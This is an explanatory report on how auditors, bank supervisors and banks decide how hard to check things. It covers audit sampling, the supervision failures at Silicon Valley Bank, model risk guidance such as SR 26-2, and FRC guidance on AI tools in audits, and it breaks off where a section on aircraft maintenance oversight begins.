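Suppose the auditor finds that one customer, recorded as owing £20,000, owes only £10,000. The company can easily correct this error, but the debt came from a sample in which each selected pound represents £125,000. Because half of the recorded debt was not owed, the auditor's best estimate of the total overstatement is half of £125,000, or £62,500.

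The upper limit rises by more than that. For a sample with one error, the 95% confidence factor is 4.74 instead of 3.00, because a sample with an average of 4.74 false pounds has a 5% chance of containing one or none. Stringer's method adds the difference, 1.74, in proportion to how much of the item was false:

$$£125{,}000 \times (3.00 + 1.74 \times 0.5) \approx £484{,}000$$

| Result of the sample | Best estimate of overstatement | 95% upper limit |
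|---|---|---|
| No errors | £0 | £375,000 |
| One debt overstated by a tenth | £12,500 | £397,000 |
| One debt overstated by half | £62,500 | £484,000 |
| One debt wholly false | £125,000 | £593,000 |

Any error in a sampled debt pushes the limit above £375,000, because an auditor who expects no errors chooses a sample just large enough to keep the limit at that figure if none are found. With a sample of 127, the limit would have stayed within £375,000 even if one sampled debt had been wholly false. Errors in debts above the interval have less effect. The auditor examines all of those debts, so an error of £20,000 in customer D's debt counts as £20,000.

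ISA 530 lets the auditor dismiss the mistake as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown that the rest of the balance is unaffected. Otherwise the auditor can test more debts, or ask the company to look for similar mistakes and correct them.

A failed sample doesn't mean the accounts are materially wrong. If £100,000 of the debts were false, well within the tolerable amount, a sample of 80 would still have a 55% chance of including at least one false debt. The PCAOB regards such false alarms as a problem of cost, since further work will normally clear the accounts. False alarms may be common. In 55 sets of receivables described in the National Academies Press survey, the median share of dollars in items with some error was 4%. At that rate, an auditor would expect about three errors in a sample of 80. The researchers had chosen sets with many errors, so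 ordinary accounts are probably cleaner, but expecting no errors in a sample still looks optimistic for many companies.

Simulations in the same survey suggest that Stringer's upper limit is often too high. His formula's limits held up in repeated tests, but nobody had satisfactorily explained why it works.

Many auditors are less strict than the formula requires. Both the American and the British standards allow sampling without statistical calculations. In a PCAOB example, an auditor with a tolerable error of $50,000 and a best estimate of $10,000 can be reasonably confident that the true error is acceptable. The furniture maker's estimated error of £62,500 is an even smaller fraction of its tolerable error of £375,000, yet it fails the statistical test. The PCAOB's example assumes that the sample was large enough to allow for the errors the auditor expected. An auditor who chose a sample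 size that allowed for no errors, and then relied on the ratio of estimated to tolerable error, would accept more risk than intended.

### Judgment in the formula

Large audit firms calculate similar sample sizes from the same inputs. For the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), the regulator entered the same hypothetical balance into seven firms' sample-size calculators. The balance was £31.5 million, performance materiality was £1.2 million, and the risk was significant, with no assurance from controls or other tests. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items, and the formula above gives 79.

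However, the review had fixed the judgments in advance, while in a real audit the team makes them. The firms generally require 90–95% confidence for a significant risk but 33–50% for a low one. For the furniture maker's debts, moving from the highest of these levels to the lowest would cut the sample from 80 to 11. Teams also decide how much evidence they have from other sources, such as controls or software that analyses every transaction.

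The FRC's inspectors looked at sampling in eight current audits and at problems found in earlier inspections. Teams that relied on other evidence usually didn't explain why they thought they had it. Several had overestimated it and tested too few items, while two had tested more than they needed. Most of the mistakes the inspectors describe reduced the auditor's work. Eight audits are too few to show how common these mistakes are, and the inspectors did not test whether different teams would give the same company the same risk grade.

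The review's simplified example shows how easily the figures can mislead. In it, a balance needs 90% confidence, and the auditor gets 60% from controls and 30% from sampling. Those percentages add up to 90, but the audit risk model multiplies the chances of missing an error. Controls that miss 40% of errors and tests that miss 70% would together miss 28%, leaving 72% confidence. To reach 90%, the sample would need to provide 75% confidence. For the furniture maker, that would mean testing 37 debts instead of 10. The firms' own calculators may well combine the evidence correctly.

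A small cut in the sample can also greatly increase the risk. If the auditor believes that controls catch half of all serious errors, they test 62 debts instead of 80. If the controls in fact catch none, testing those 18 fewer debts doubles the audit risk from the intended 5% to 10%.

Multiplying the risks is valid if the auditor estimates each one for the errors that got past the previous stage. The PCAOB's definitions are worded this way, but its appendix also describes the risks as independent, although they often have a common cause. Suppose that four-fifths of serious errors are honest mistakes. Controls miss half of these, and the auditor's tests miss a tenth of the rest, so 5% go undetected. The other fifth are frauds by managers, who bypass the controls and forge documents well enough to fool the auditor 80% of the time. The overall audit risk is then 20%, but an auditor who had estimated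 the risks from honest mistakes would believe it was 5%.

An audit risk of 5% means a 5% chance that a balance is materially wrong and the auditor approves it. The FRC review describes auditors as taking 95% confidence to mean a 95% probability that a balance is not materially wrong, but the probability for an approved balance can be lower. Consider 100 balances, of which 50 contain a material error that controls have missed. Tests with a detection risk of 10% find 45 of these errors and miss five, so the audit risk is 5%, as planned. But investors see only the balances that pass. If all 50 sound balances pass as well, five of the 55 approved balances are wrong, or about 9%.

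The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022) calls risk assessment "a matter of professional judgment, rather than a matter capable of precise measurement" and does not require auditors to use a formula. An audit provides reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute degree of confidence. The standards also require auditors to revise their risk assessment if they find more errors than the assessment implied.

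That last safeguard is weakest when auditors trust controls too much, which is when they most need it. An auditor who wrongly believes that controls catch nine errors in ten will test only 19 debts. A sample that small has an even chance of missing a £375,000 overstatement, and if it does, the auditor has no reason to reconsider that belief.

### Errors that sampling misses

Monetary unit sampling is designed to find overstatements. A customer who owes £100,000 but appears in the books at £1,000 has less than a 1% chance of selection, and a customer missing from the books has no chance. How much this matters depends on the type of balance. According to the National Academies Press survey, errors in receivables tend to be overstatements, errors in stock are overstatements and understatements about equally often, and errors in the bills a company owes tend to be understatements.

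A larger sample from the same list would not find items missing from that list. The PCAOB tells auditors to sample from a source that would include them. To find unrecorded bills, auditors can check whether any payments the company made after year-end were for earlier purchases. To find unrecorded sales, they can start with shipping documents.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they overlook a fifth of the false debts they examine, perhaps because the paperwork looks genuine, the detection risk for a sample of 80 rises from 5% to about 9%. The PCAOB assumes in its model that good training and supervision make the risk of overlooking errors negligible.

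Even someone who reads every sampled invoice perfectly will miss most rare errors, because most of them never enter the sample. If false debts total £375,000, a sample of 80 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but it has only an 8% chance of including a single false debt of £10,000. This is usually acceptable because £10,000 is not material by size. But a £5,000 bribe may be material by nature, and if it were hidden among £10 million of expenses, it would have only a 4% chance of selection at the same sampling interval.

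Auditors can therefore choose some items because they look suspicious, rather than by formula. The FRC review found one team that did this well, using a good understanding of the company's risks to select items. Most teams gave no reason for their choices, and those that did usually cited size, for example "selecting everything over 50% of performance materiality". Monetary unit sampling already favours large items, so choosing more of them does little to find a small payment that someone wanted to hide.

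## How do bank supervisors direct their scrutiny, and how did it fail at Silicon Valley Bank?

Unlike auditors, who give an opinion on a year that is already over, bank supervisors have to judge whether a bank will survive the next one. American supervisors direct their effort by grading every bank, sorting banks into tiers by size and issuing formal findings when something needs fixing. They did all of this at Silicon Valley Bank, but it still collapsed in March 2023. Regulators and their critics still disagree about which of the bank's weaknesses supervisors should have concentrated on.

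### Grades, tiers and findings

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also repays insured depositors when a bank fails, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). All three grade banks with a system called CAMELS, after the initials of its six components.

| Component | What examiners judge |
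|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the owners' money could absorb likely losses |
| Asset quality | Whether borrowers will repay |
| Management | Whether directors and managers control the bank's risks |
| Earnings | Whether profits are adequate and likely to last |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank could pay depositors who want their money back |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much a change in interest rates or other prices would cost |

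Examiners grade each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They have traditionally given management extra weight in the overall grade, called the composite, which isn't an average of the component grades.

Regulators fully examine small banks in good condition every 18 months and all other banks every 12. Size also determines who examines a bank. The Federal Reserve's review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure describes two of its tiers. Banks with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion are "regional", and the hours examiners spend on each depend partly on a risk score. Each bank above $100 billion gets a dedicated supervisory team that monitors it all year, stricter rules on capital and liquidity, and "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners ask several large banks the same questions at once. The eight American banks that regulators consider important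 to the global financial system have a separate programme.

When examiners find a weakness that a bank has to correct, they issue a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank's problems are serious enough, the agency can take enforcement action, ranging from a private written agreement to a public order.

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises more than 100 of the euro area's largest banks, reviews each of them every year. It grades each bank from 1 to 4 on its business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital and its risks to liquidity. It then sets an extra capital requirement for each bank, and a bank with poor grades can expect a higher one. A poor CAMELS grade has no such direct effect on required capital, and CAMELS has no separate grade for the business model, where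 many of Silicon Valley Bank's troubles began.

### The bank and the run

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. When investors poured money into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited it there. The bank's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $100 billion in 2020 and more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

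The bank put much of the new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which are safe if held to the end but lose value when interest rates rise. A bond that pays $1.50 a year for ten years and then returns $100 is worth only about $80 if new ten-year bonds pay $4 a year. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can leave that loss out of its reported capital. Silicon Valley Bank held $98 billion of bonds this way in 2021. Its capital at the end of 2022 was $15.5 billion, so a 16% fall in the value of those bonds would have erased it.

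Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. As rates started to rise, the bank removed its hedges, contracts that would have protected it against the increase. Its customers began to spend their deposits as venture funding fell sharply. More than 94% of deposits by value were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

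On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise $2 billion of new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March. The bank couldn't pay, and California's regulator closed it. The FDIC later put the cost to its insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

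The bank's supervisors had been busy throughout.

| Date | Supervisors' action |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Fed raises the threshold for its large-bank tier from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| February 2021 | The bank moves into the large-bank tier |
| May 2021 | The outgoing team grades the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | Examiners issue urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
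| August 2022 | Supervisors lower the composite grade to 3, "less than satisfactory" |
| November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding on the bank's interest-rate models |
| March 2023 | The bank fails with 31 findings open, about three times the average for its peers |

### A tier that lagged behind growth

By the threshold in force at the start of 2018, Silicon Valley Bank was just big enough for the large-bank tier. The Fed doubled the threshold that July after a change in the law, and its review estimates that this delayed closer supervision by at least three years. Examiners spent fewer hours on the bank from 2017 to 2019 even as it grew, and fewer still in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted examinations. They didn't step up their work as the bank neared $100 billion in assets, partly because senior Fed officials worried that examiners would impose the stricter rules too early.

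The Fed had no proper plan for the handover either. In March 2021, the new team asked for 12 more people, which would have brought it to 20. The request was approved in June, but the team still had only 15 people in December 2022. The old team's last grades, issued in May 2021, covered 2020. The next set did not come until August 2022, when the bank was about twice its 2020 size.

A lower threshold would have helped, but size is a crude measure of risk. Two banks with $60 billion each are placed in the same tier even if one has millions of unrelated depositors and the other relies on customers who all need venture capital. The Fed was supposed to make up for this by using a risk score to assign more supervisory hours to risky banks. The inspector general recommended that the Fed reconsider whether its scoring models suited banks with concentrated businesses or rapid growth.

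### A known risk with a good grade

Supervisors knew that customers could withdraw their deposits quickly. The inspector general quotes a March 2019 examination report that described the bank's funding as concentrated and potentially volatile at short notice. That same month, supervisors gave the bank a 1 for liquidity, the best possible grade. Supervisors and managers seem to have assumed that the customers were loyal.

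The grades were slow to reflect the danger from interest rates as well, although the Fed itself was setting those rates.

| Component | May 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | 2 | 2 |
| Asset quality | 2 | 2 |
| Management | 2 | 3 |
| Earnings | 2 | 2 |
| Liquidity | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 2 | 2 |
| **Composite** | **2** | **3** |

Seven months before the run on Silicon Valley Bank, which had huge losses on its bonds, supervisors still rated its liquidity and sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory. This was partly because their 2021 liquidity examination reviewed how the bank managed its liquidity, but not the cash and bonds it held. The inspector general concluded that supervisors of large banks tended to focus on risk management processes, and that they should have examined much more closely how rising interest rates would affect the bank's bonds.

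### Findings that did not lead to action

By the autumn of 2021, the new team had seen enough to consider grading the bank's governance "deficient". The team and officials at the Fed's board held back because they thought they needed more evidence and because the previous team had graded the bank satisfactory only months earlier. They waited for another examination, and the bank received the lower grade in August 2022.

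That grade created a presumption that the Fed would take at least informal enforcement action. Officials began drafting an agreement with the bank, but several offices had to approve it, and some wanted to wait for the results of further examinations. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed. The Fed had also told the bank in 2021 to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because staff thought policymakers would not support it.

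Senior officials had information about the risk 14 weeks before the bank failed. On 1 December 2022, the team sent them a memo reporting that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. The memo also warned that if withdrawals forced the bank to sell its bonds, the losses would reduce its earnings.

Fed staff told the reviewers that, after 2018, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required this, and the reviewers admitted that the pressure's effect on Silicon Valley Bank was hard to judge. The reviewers also had a stake in the findings, since Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review and it criticised his predecessor's policies. His successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another review of the failure. *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell,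 2026) reports that she said its early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors.

### The rule of August 2026

Banks had complained for years that examiners issued too many findings about matters with little bearing on the banks' finances, as the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine's *Regulators Raise the Bar* (2026) notes. The OCC and the FDIC responded in August with a joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November. It covers 986 institutions under the OCC and 2,700 under the FDIC.

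Examiners at the two agencies can now issue a formal finding on only two grounds. The first is an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to under current or foreseeable conditions. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts as such harm. The second is a violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to use this ground only for substantive violations, such as repeated breaches or self-dealing by insiders. To enforce against an "unsafe or unsound practice", an agency must meet a stricter test, that harm is likely.

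Examiners can mention any lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to act on or show to its directors. They cannot turn an observation into a formal finding just because the bank ignores it year after year, but they can consider the weakness when they grade the bank. In *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, Sanneh (2026) writes that this gives banks more of the responsibility for managing such risks.

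The agencies refused to define "material" as a number and left the assessment to examiners' judgment, which must rest on "objective facts and sound reasoning". Examiners do not have to quantify the likelihood or size of the harm either, because the agencies thought that would give a false sense of precision. The agencies also declined to use the definition from securities law, which concerns how information affects investors, whereas supervisors assess how much damage a weakness could do to the bank. The threshold depends on risk, so a large, complex bank reaches it with a smaller loss, relative to its size, than a simple bank does.

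The OCC expects to issue fewer findings and save banks more than $100 million a year. It acknowledges that the narrower test could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely because examiners will have more time for the risks that matter most.

### The Federal Reserve's separate position

The rule would not have covered Silicon Valley Bank, because the Fed supervised the bank and did not join the rule. The Fed has instead adopted similar standards through guidance to its staff, which is easier to change than a rule. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) sets out the April 2026 version.

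| | Test for a formal finding on safety | Test for enforcement on safety |
|---|---|---|
| OCC and FDIC rule | Could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm | Likely to do material financial harm |
| Fed guidance, April 2026 | "Significant probability of significant harm" | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |

Harm that has already happened can also meet each test if it is serious enough. Unlike the other two agencies, the Fed was developing numerical tests. Under one of them, a loss counts as significant if it would leave the bank less than "well capitalised", even if this shows only when the bank's assets are valued at market prices. Silicon Valley Bank would very probably have met this test during 2022, because the test includes the bond losses that the bank's reported capital left out.

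Other parts of the April guidance make supervision lighter. Examiners should normally accept internal auditors' word that a bank has fixed a problem, and should close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. Horizontal examinations of large banks need special approval. On 24 September, the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) added guidance on other issues.

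The guidance also tells examiners to stop giving management extra weight in the composite grade. FFIEC (2026), a proposal from the council where the agencies agree on common standards, would make the same change to CAMELS for every bank. It was still pending in late August. At Silicon Valley Bank, management was the only component that fell below satisfactory in 2022, with a grade of 3. The other five were graded 2, so the composite might well have stayed at 2 if management had carried no extra weight. Supporters of the change could answer that examiners who focused on financial risk would have marked down liquidity and market risk instead.

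About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion are now rated well managed, far more than in 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The Fed changed the grading system in the meantime, so the increase is weak evidence that the banks are better run.

### Do minor findings predict major failures?

The OCC and FDIC cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risk. Opponents of the rule argued in comments to the agencies that poor policies and record-keeping are early signs of financial trouble, and that by the time harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. Both sides can find support in the 31 findings that were open when the bank failed. The list below sorts the findings from the Fed's review by subject.

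| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Computer systems, data and information security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 |
| Capital planning and lending | 3 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate models | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Thirteen of the findings concerned technology. Only one concerned interest rates, and it came in November 2022, eight months after rates began to rise. The seven findings from before the new team took over were all about technology, data or suppliers. A director who read the whole list would have had trouble telling which items could destroy the bank.

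The critics' best evidence is the six liquidity findings, which examiners issued 16 months before the run. The findings covered policies and procedures such as the bank's emergency funding plan, its stress tests and its method of sorting depositors by how likely they were to leave. The weaknesses were in exactly the areas where the bank later failed.

The new rule would probably still have allowed those six findings. The agencies cite poor emergency funding arrangements as an example of something that could threaten the insurance fund. They also argue that throughout 2022 examiners could have called a large rise in interest rates "reasonably foreseeable" and issued a finding on that basis. But the bank had bought most of its bonds by the end of 2021. To stop those purchases, examiners would have had to make the case while rates were near zero. In autumn 2021, the same examiners doubted that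 they could justify a lower governance grade even with liquidity findings to support it. A rule that requires more justification could make such hesitation more common. The agencies respond that examiners with fewer trivial findings to write up will have more time to build a case.

The total of 31 findings is weaker evidence than it looks. Examiners issued 24 of them after the large-bank team took over and hours rose sharply, so the total partly reflects greater scrutiny. Findings can also stay open after a bank has fixed the problem. The Fed's inspector general found that staff took "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved issues, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*. The OCC and FDIC say their examiners also often kept findings open to see whether a fix would last.

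One failed bank can't show whether minor findings predict failure, because many banks with long lists of findings survive. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 banks have many minor findings, and that ten banks fail over the next few years, six of them from that group. The failure rate is then 3% among the 200, six times the 0.5% rate among the rest. The critics would be right that minor findings are a warning, but 194 of the 200 banks survive, so the agencies would also be right that such findings are a poor guide to where to send examiners. A proper test would also compare banks with similar finances, to see whether the findings help predict failure better than the accounts alone, and would allow for banks that survived because they fixed what examiners found.

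Neither side put forward such a test. The agencies objected that the critics had not demonstrated the link and said it did not match their own supervisory experience, but they published no figures to show this. The new rule may make the question harder to settle, because it bars examiners from tracking whether banks act on their observations, beyond routine record-keeping. Examiners will still record those observations, but a future researcher may struggle to tell which banks fixed small weaknesses and which left them alone.

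## How do banks and audit firms decide how hard to check their own models?

In November 2022, examiners criticised the models that Silicon Valley Bank used to estimate its exposure to interest rates. Large banks use many models to turn data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. No bank has enough experts to check them all thoroughly, so each must decide which ones need the most checking, much as supervisors do with banks. Audit firms now face the same choice with the AI tools they give their staff. The rules for bank models and audit tools are the closest that exist to rules for checking an AI system.

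### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a severe downturn. Too few independent people were questioning those models, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker. The Fed and the OCC responded in April 2011 with guidance called SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017.

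On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year, so some smaller banks had apparently been doing more than the old guidance called for. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 advice on credit scoring in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change.

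The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can still act if managing models poorly leads to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law. It is unclear how much freedom this gives banks. SR 11-7 was also officially only guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule.

### Inherent risk and materiality

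SR 26-2 separates how likely a model is to be wrong from how much an error would matter. The first, inherent risk, is higher when the model is more complex, rests on more assumptions, or uses poor or scarce data. The second, materiality, combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is what the output is used for, and models that help a bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally rank above the rest.

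In a company's accounts, materiality describes an error. Here it describes the model's importance before anyone has found an error.

The agencies provide no formula or scoring grid, so each bank draws up its own. A hypothetical bank might grade two of its models like this.

| | Branch model | Deposit model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Number of customers who will visit each branch next week | Amount that depositors will withdraw if interest rates rise |
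| Method | Neural network with hundreds of inputs | Statistical formula with two inputs |
| Inherent risk | High, because it is complex and hard to explain | Medium, because it is simple but uses data from ten years of steady rates |
| Exposure | $3 million a year in staff costs | $30 billion of deposits |
| Purpose | Scheduling staff | Managing the bank's financial risk |
| Materiality | Low | High |

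The bank checks the branch model less, even though it is the more likely of the two to be wrong. The bank can just list the model in its inventory, monitor its accuracy and watch for changes that would make it material.

The deposit model needs full validation, normally before anyone uses it. Validators start by reviewing its design, data and assumptions. At this stage, they should ask whether they can learn anything about a steep rise in rates from ten years of steady ones. If a model is too complicated to judge its theory directly, validators can compare it with other models or use techniques that show which inputs drive its output.

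Next, they compare the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that a rise in interest rates would drive away 4% of deposits ($1.2 billion), but 9% ($2.7 billion) left. That gap would probably exceed the bank's limit, and the bank would have to adjust or rebuild the model. Finally, the bank monitors the model as its customers and markets change. If it took on hundreds of start-ups with large uninsured deposits, the old formula might no longer be accurate.

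For the deposit model, the comparison with outcomes may come too late, because the formula isn't really tested until rates rise. By then the bank may already own the wrong bonds. Of these checks, only the conceptual review could expose the problem in time, and it depends on someone's judgment about events that are missing from the data.

Materiality can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a manager notices that customers stop visiting their branch shortly before they close their accounts, and starts feeding the neural network's branch forecasts into the deposit model. The bank's model of $30 billion of deposits now depends partly on the network's output, so the bank should validate the network for this new use. It will only know to do this if it tracks who uses each model's output.

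This method depends heavily on the first grade being right. The bank grades its own models, and once it has rated a model immaterial, it does little of the work that might show the grade was wrong.

### Effective challenge

The agencies want a bank's models to undergo effective challenge, their term for critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. The challengers need enough expertise to find flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to make the bank act. A junior analyst might see that the deposit model's data are useless for predicting a steep rise in rates. If the head of treasury can ignore her, she has the expertise and independence but not the standing that effective challenge requires.

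Banks can organise model validation as they like. The agencies judge it by its rigour and do not require a separate department, though they warn about conflicts of interest between model builders and validators. Internal auditors generally check whether the bank's process for managing models works, rather than repeating the validation.

Effective challenge is harder when the bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its code or data secret. The bank is still supposed to learn as much as it can about how the model works and to compare its results with real outcomes.

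### Models that fail together

A bank can grade every model correctly and still underestimate its total risk. Suppose it has ten models, each with a 5% chance of going badly wrong in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 1%. But if all ten use the same forecast of house prices, and fail exactly when that forecast is wrong, the chance that all ten fail at once is 5%. Each model has the same 5% risk in both cases, so grades for individual models would not reveal the difference.

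SR 26-2 therefore advises banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one. They should look for models that share data, assumptions or methods, or that depend on each other's output. The invented bank's manager created such a dependency by feeding the branch forecasts into the deposit model.

### What the guidance leaves out

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, so a bank would apply it to a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. If a language model reads the same applications and drafts the decisions, the guidance doesn't apply, and the bank has to work out suitable controls from its general risk management.

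The American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and had slowed careful use of them, but it criticizes the agencies for removing the framework without replacing it. It warns especially about chains of AI agents, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input.

The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request imposes no rules but helps agencies decide whether to write any, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no clear public record of its release since. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the Fed's Michelle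 Bowman has called for a review of whether the existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

Bank examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the group that represents state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, gave those agencies their own set of questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

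On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what the OCC used to call AI. Its main principle is that controls could get stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Most rules-based software wouldn't count as a model under SR 26-2.

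Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse the system's decisions. Depending on the stakes, a person might approve each action in advance or watch the system and step in when necessary. Banks could also monitor for rare but seriously harmful events, which an average accuracy figure can hide.

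The framework sets no requirements for banks, and it is weaker than SR 26-2 on models that fail together. A bank may consider a system's links to other systems when classifying it, but the OCC does not ask for an assessment of aggregate AI risk. That is a strange omission if a bank's customer service, fraud detection and lending tools all run on the same language model.

Canada and the UK set the scope differently, and neither country's guidance excludes generative AI. The Canadian bank regulator's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The Bank of England's SS1/23, in force since May 2024, includes some models whose output is not a number.

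### AI tools in audit firms

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for specialists who build AI tools for audit teams at British firms, and it covers three ways a tool could damage an audit.

A language model's output may be deficient because the model invents information, leaves it out, distorts its meaning, reasons badly or contradicts itself. In a system with several components, a small error in one step can become a large one later. The instructions may also be at fault. In one FRC example, an auditor asks a tool to assess each of a company's controls and combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that the controls share. The tool follows the instructions and makes the controls look stronger than they are.

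People may also misuse sound output. Suppose a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts may not look for the other obligations in them.

Finally, the firm's own audit method may be at fault, if it lets teams treat the output as stronger evidence than auditing standards allow.

The FRC expects firms to manage these risks through the design of the tool, a certification process, staff training and human review. Firms certify a tool for a particular use, so one approved for summarising minutes would need new tests before it could be used to assess controls. The tests should include ordinary cases, unusual ones and known weaknesses, as well as a wide variety of other cases, because it is hard to predict where a language model will do badly. Firms usually can't inspect the data that trained the model, so they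 rely more on testing its output. They may certify the tool again after a significant update, a change of use or a run of errors, or because enough time has passed.

There is no pass mark that a tool must reach in testing. A firm can accept more errors in testing if people will review the output closely, and it can reduce that review if the tool has tested well. If auditors write their own instructions for the tool, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to how it will perform, so the output may need more review.

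The FRC works through the example of a tool that summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The tool first divides the minutes into numbered passages, and must cite a passage for everything it includes. It summarises each meeting separately, then looks for themes across the whole year, and finally combines the summaries with the themes. It includes anything whose relevance is unclear. The citations help the auditor catch invented content, but they can't reveal omissions, so the auditor must still read the minutes. The tool may therefore save little reading, and its value lies in directing the auditor's attention.

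Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers trust the tool too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The FRC tells firms to train staff to resist it. Some teams in its sampling review put too much faith in other evidence, and such teams could also put too much faith in a fluent AI tool.

### Testing every transaction

Software can examine every transaction in a company's books, which removes the risk that auditors will miss an error because it was not in the sample. The FRC cautions that the evidence about each item may be less conclusive than evidence from traditional testing.

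Suppose a company has 20,000 supplier invoices, of which 20 are false. An auditor who examines 80 at random has about an 8% chance of seeing any of the false ones. Now suppose a tool reads all 20,000 and flags 60% of the false invoices and 2% of the genuine ones.

| | False | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 400 | 412 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 19,580 | 19,588 |

If the auditor examines 80 of the flagged invoices, the chance of seeing at least one false invoice rises to about 93%, a large improvement for the same amount of human work.

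The auditor still has to decide how to handle the other 332 flags, nearly all of which are false alarms. Making the tool more sensitive would catch more of the false invoices but would probably add many more false alarms. The auditor also has to decide how far to trust the 19,588 invoices that the tool passed. The tool checks only the documents it receives, so it may pass every convincing invoice for goods that never arrived. Comparing a small random sample of the passed invoices with warehouse records could reveal this.

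The FRC thinks it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically, and leaves the auditor to judge. It does not require a new procedure to match the old one in every respect. A firm may accept a greater risk of faulty output from a tool if using it makes the whole audit less likely to miss a material error. For the invoices, whether the tool does this depends largely on the 60% detection rate, which the firm has to estimate from false invoices that someone has already recognised.

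## How is aircraft maintenance checked, and where has the checking fallen short?

Airlines' own mechanics do most aircraft checks, on schedules that engineers base on what would happen if each part failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the airlines. It has too few inspectors to watch more than a small fraction of repairs, so it tries to send them where an airline's maintenance is weakest. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes the FAA, has criticised these efforts since at least 2002.

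### From a failure to a task

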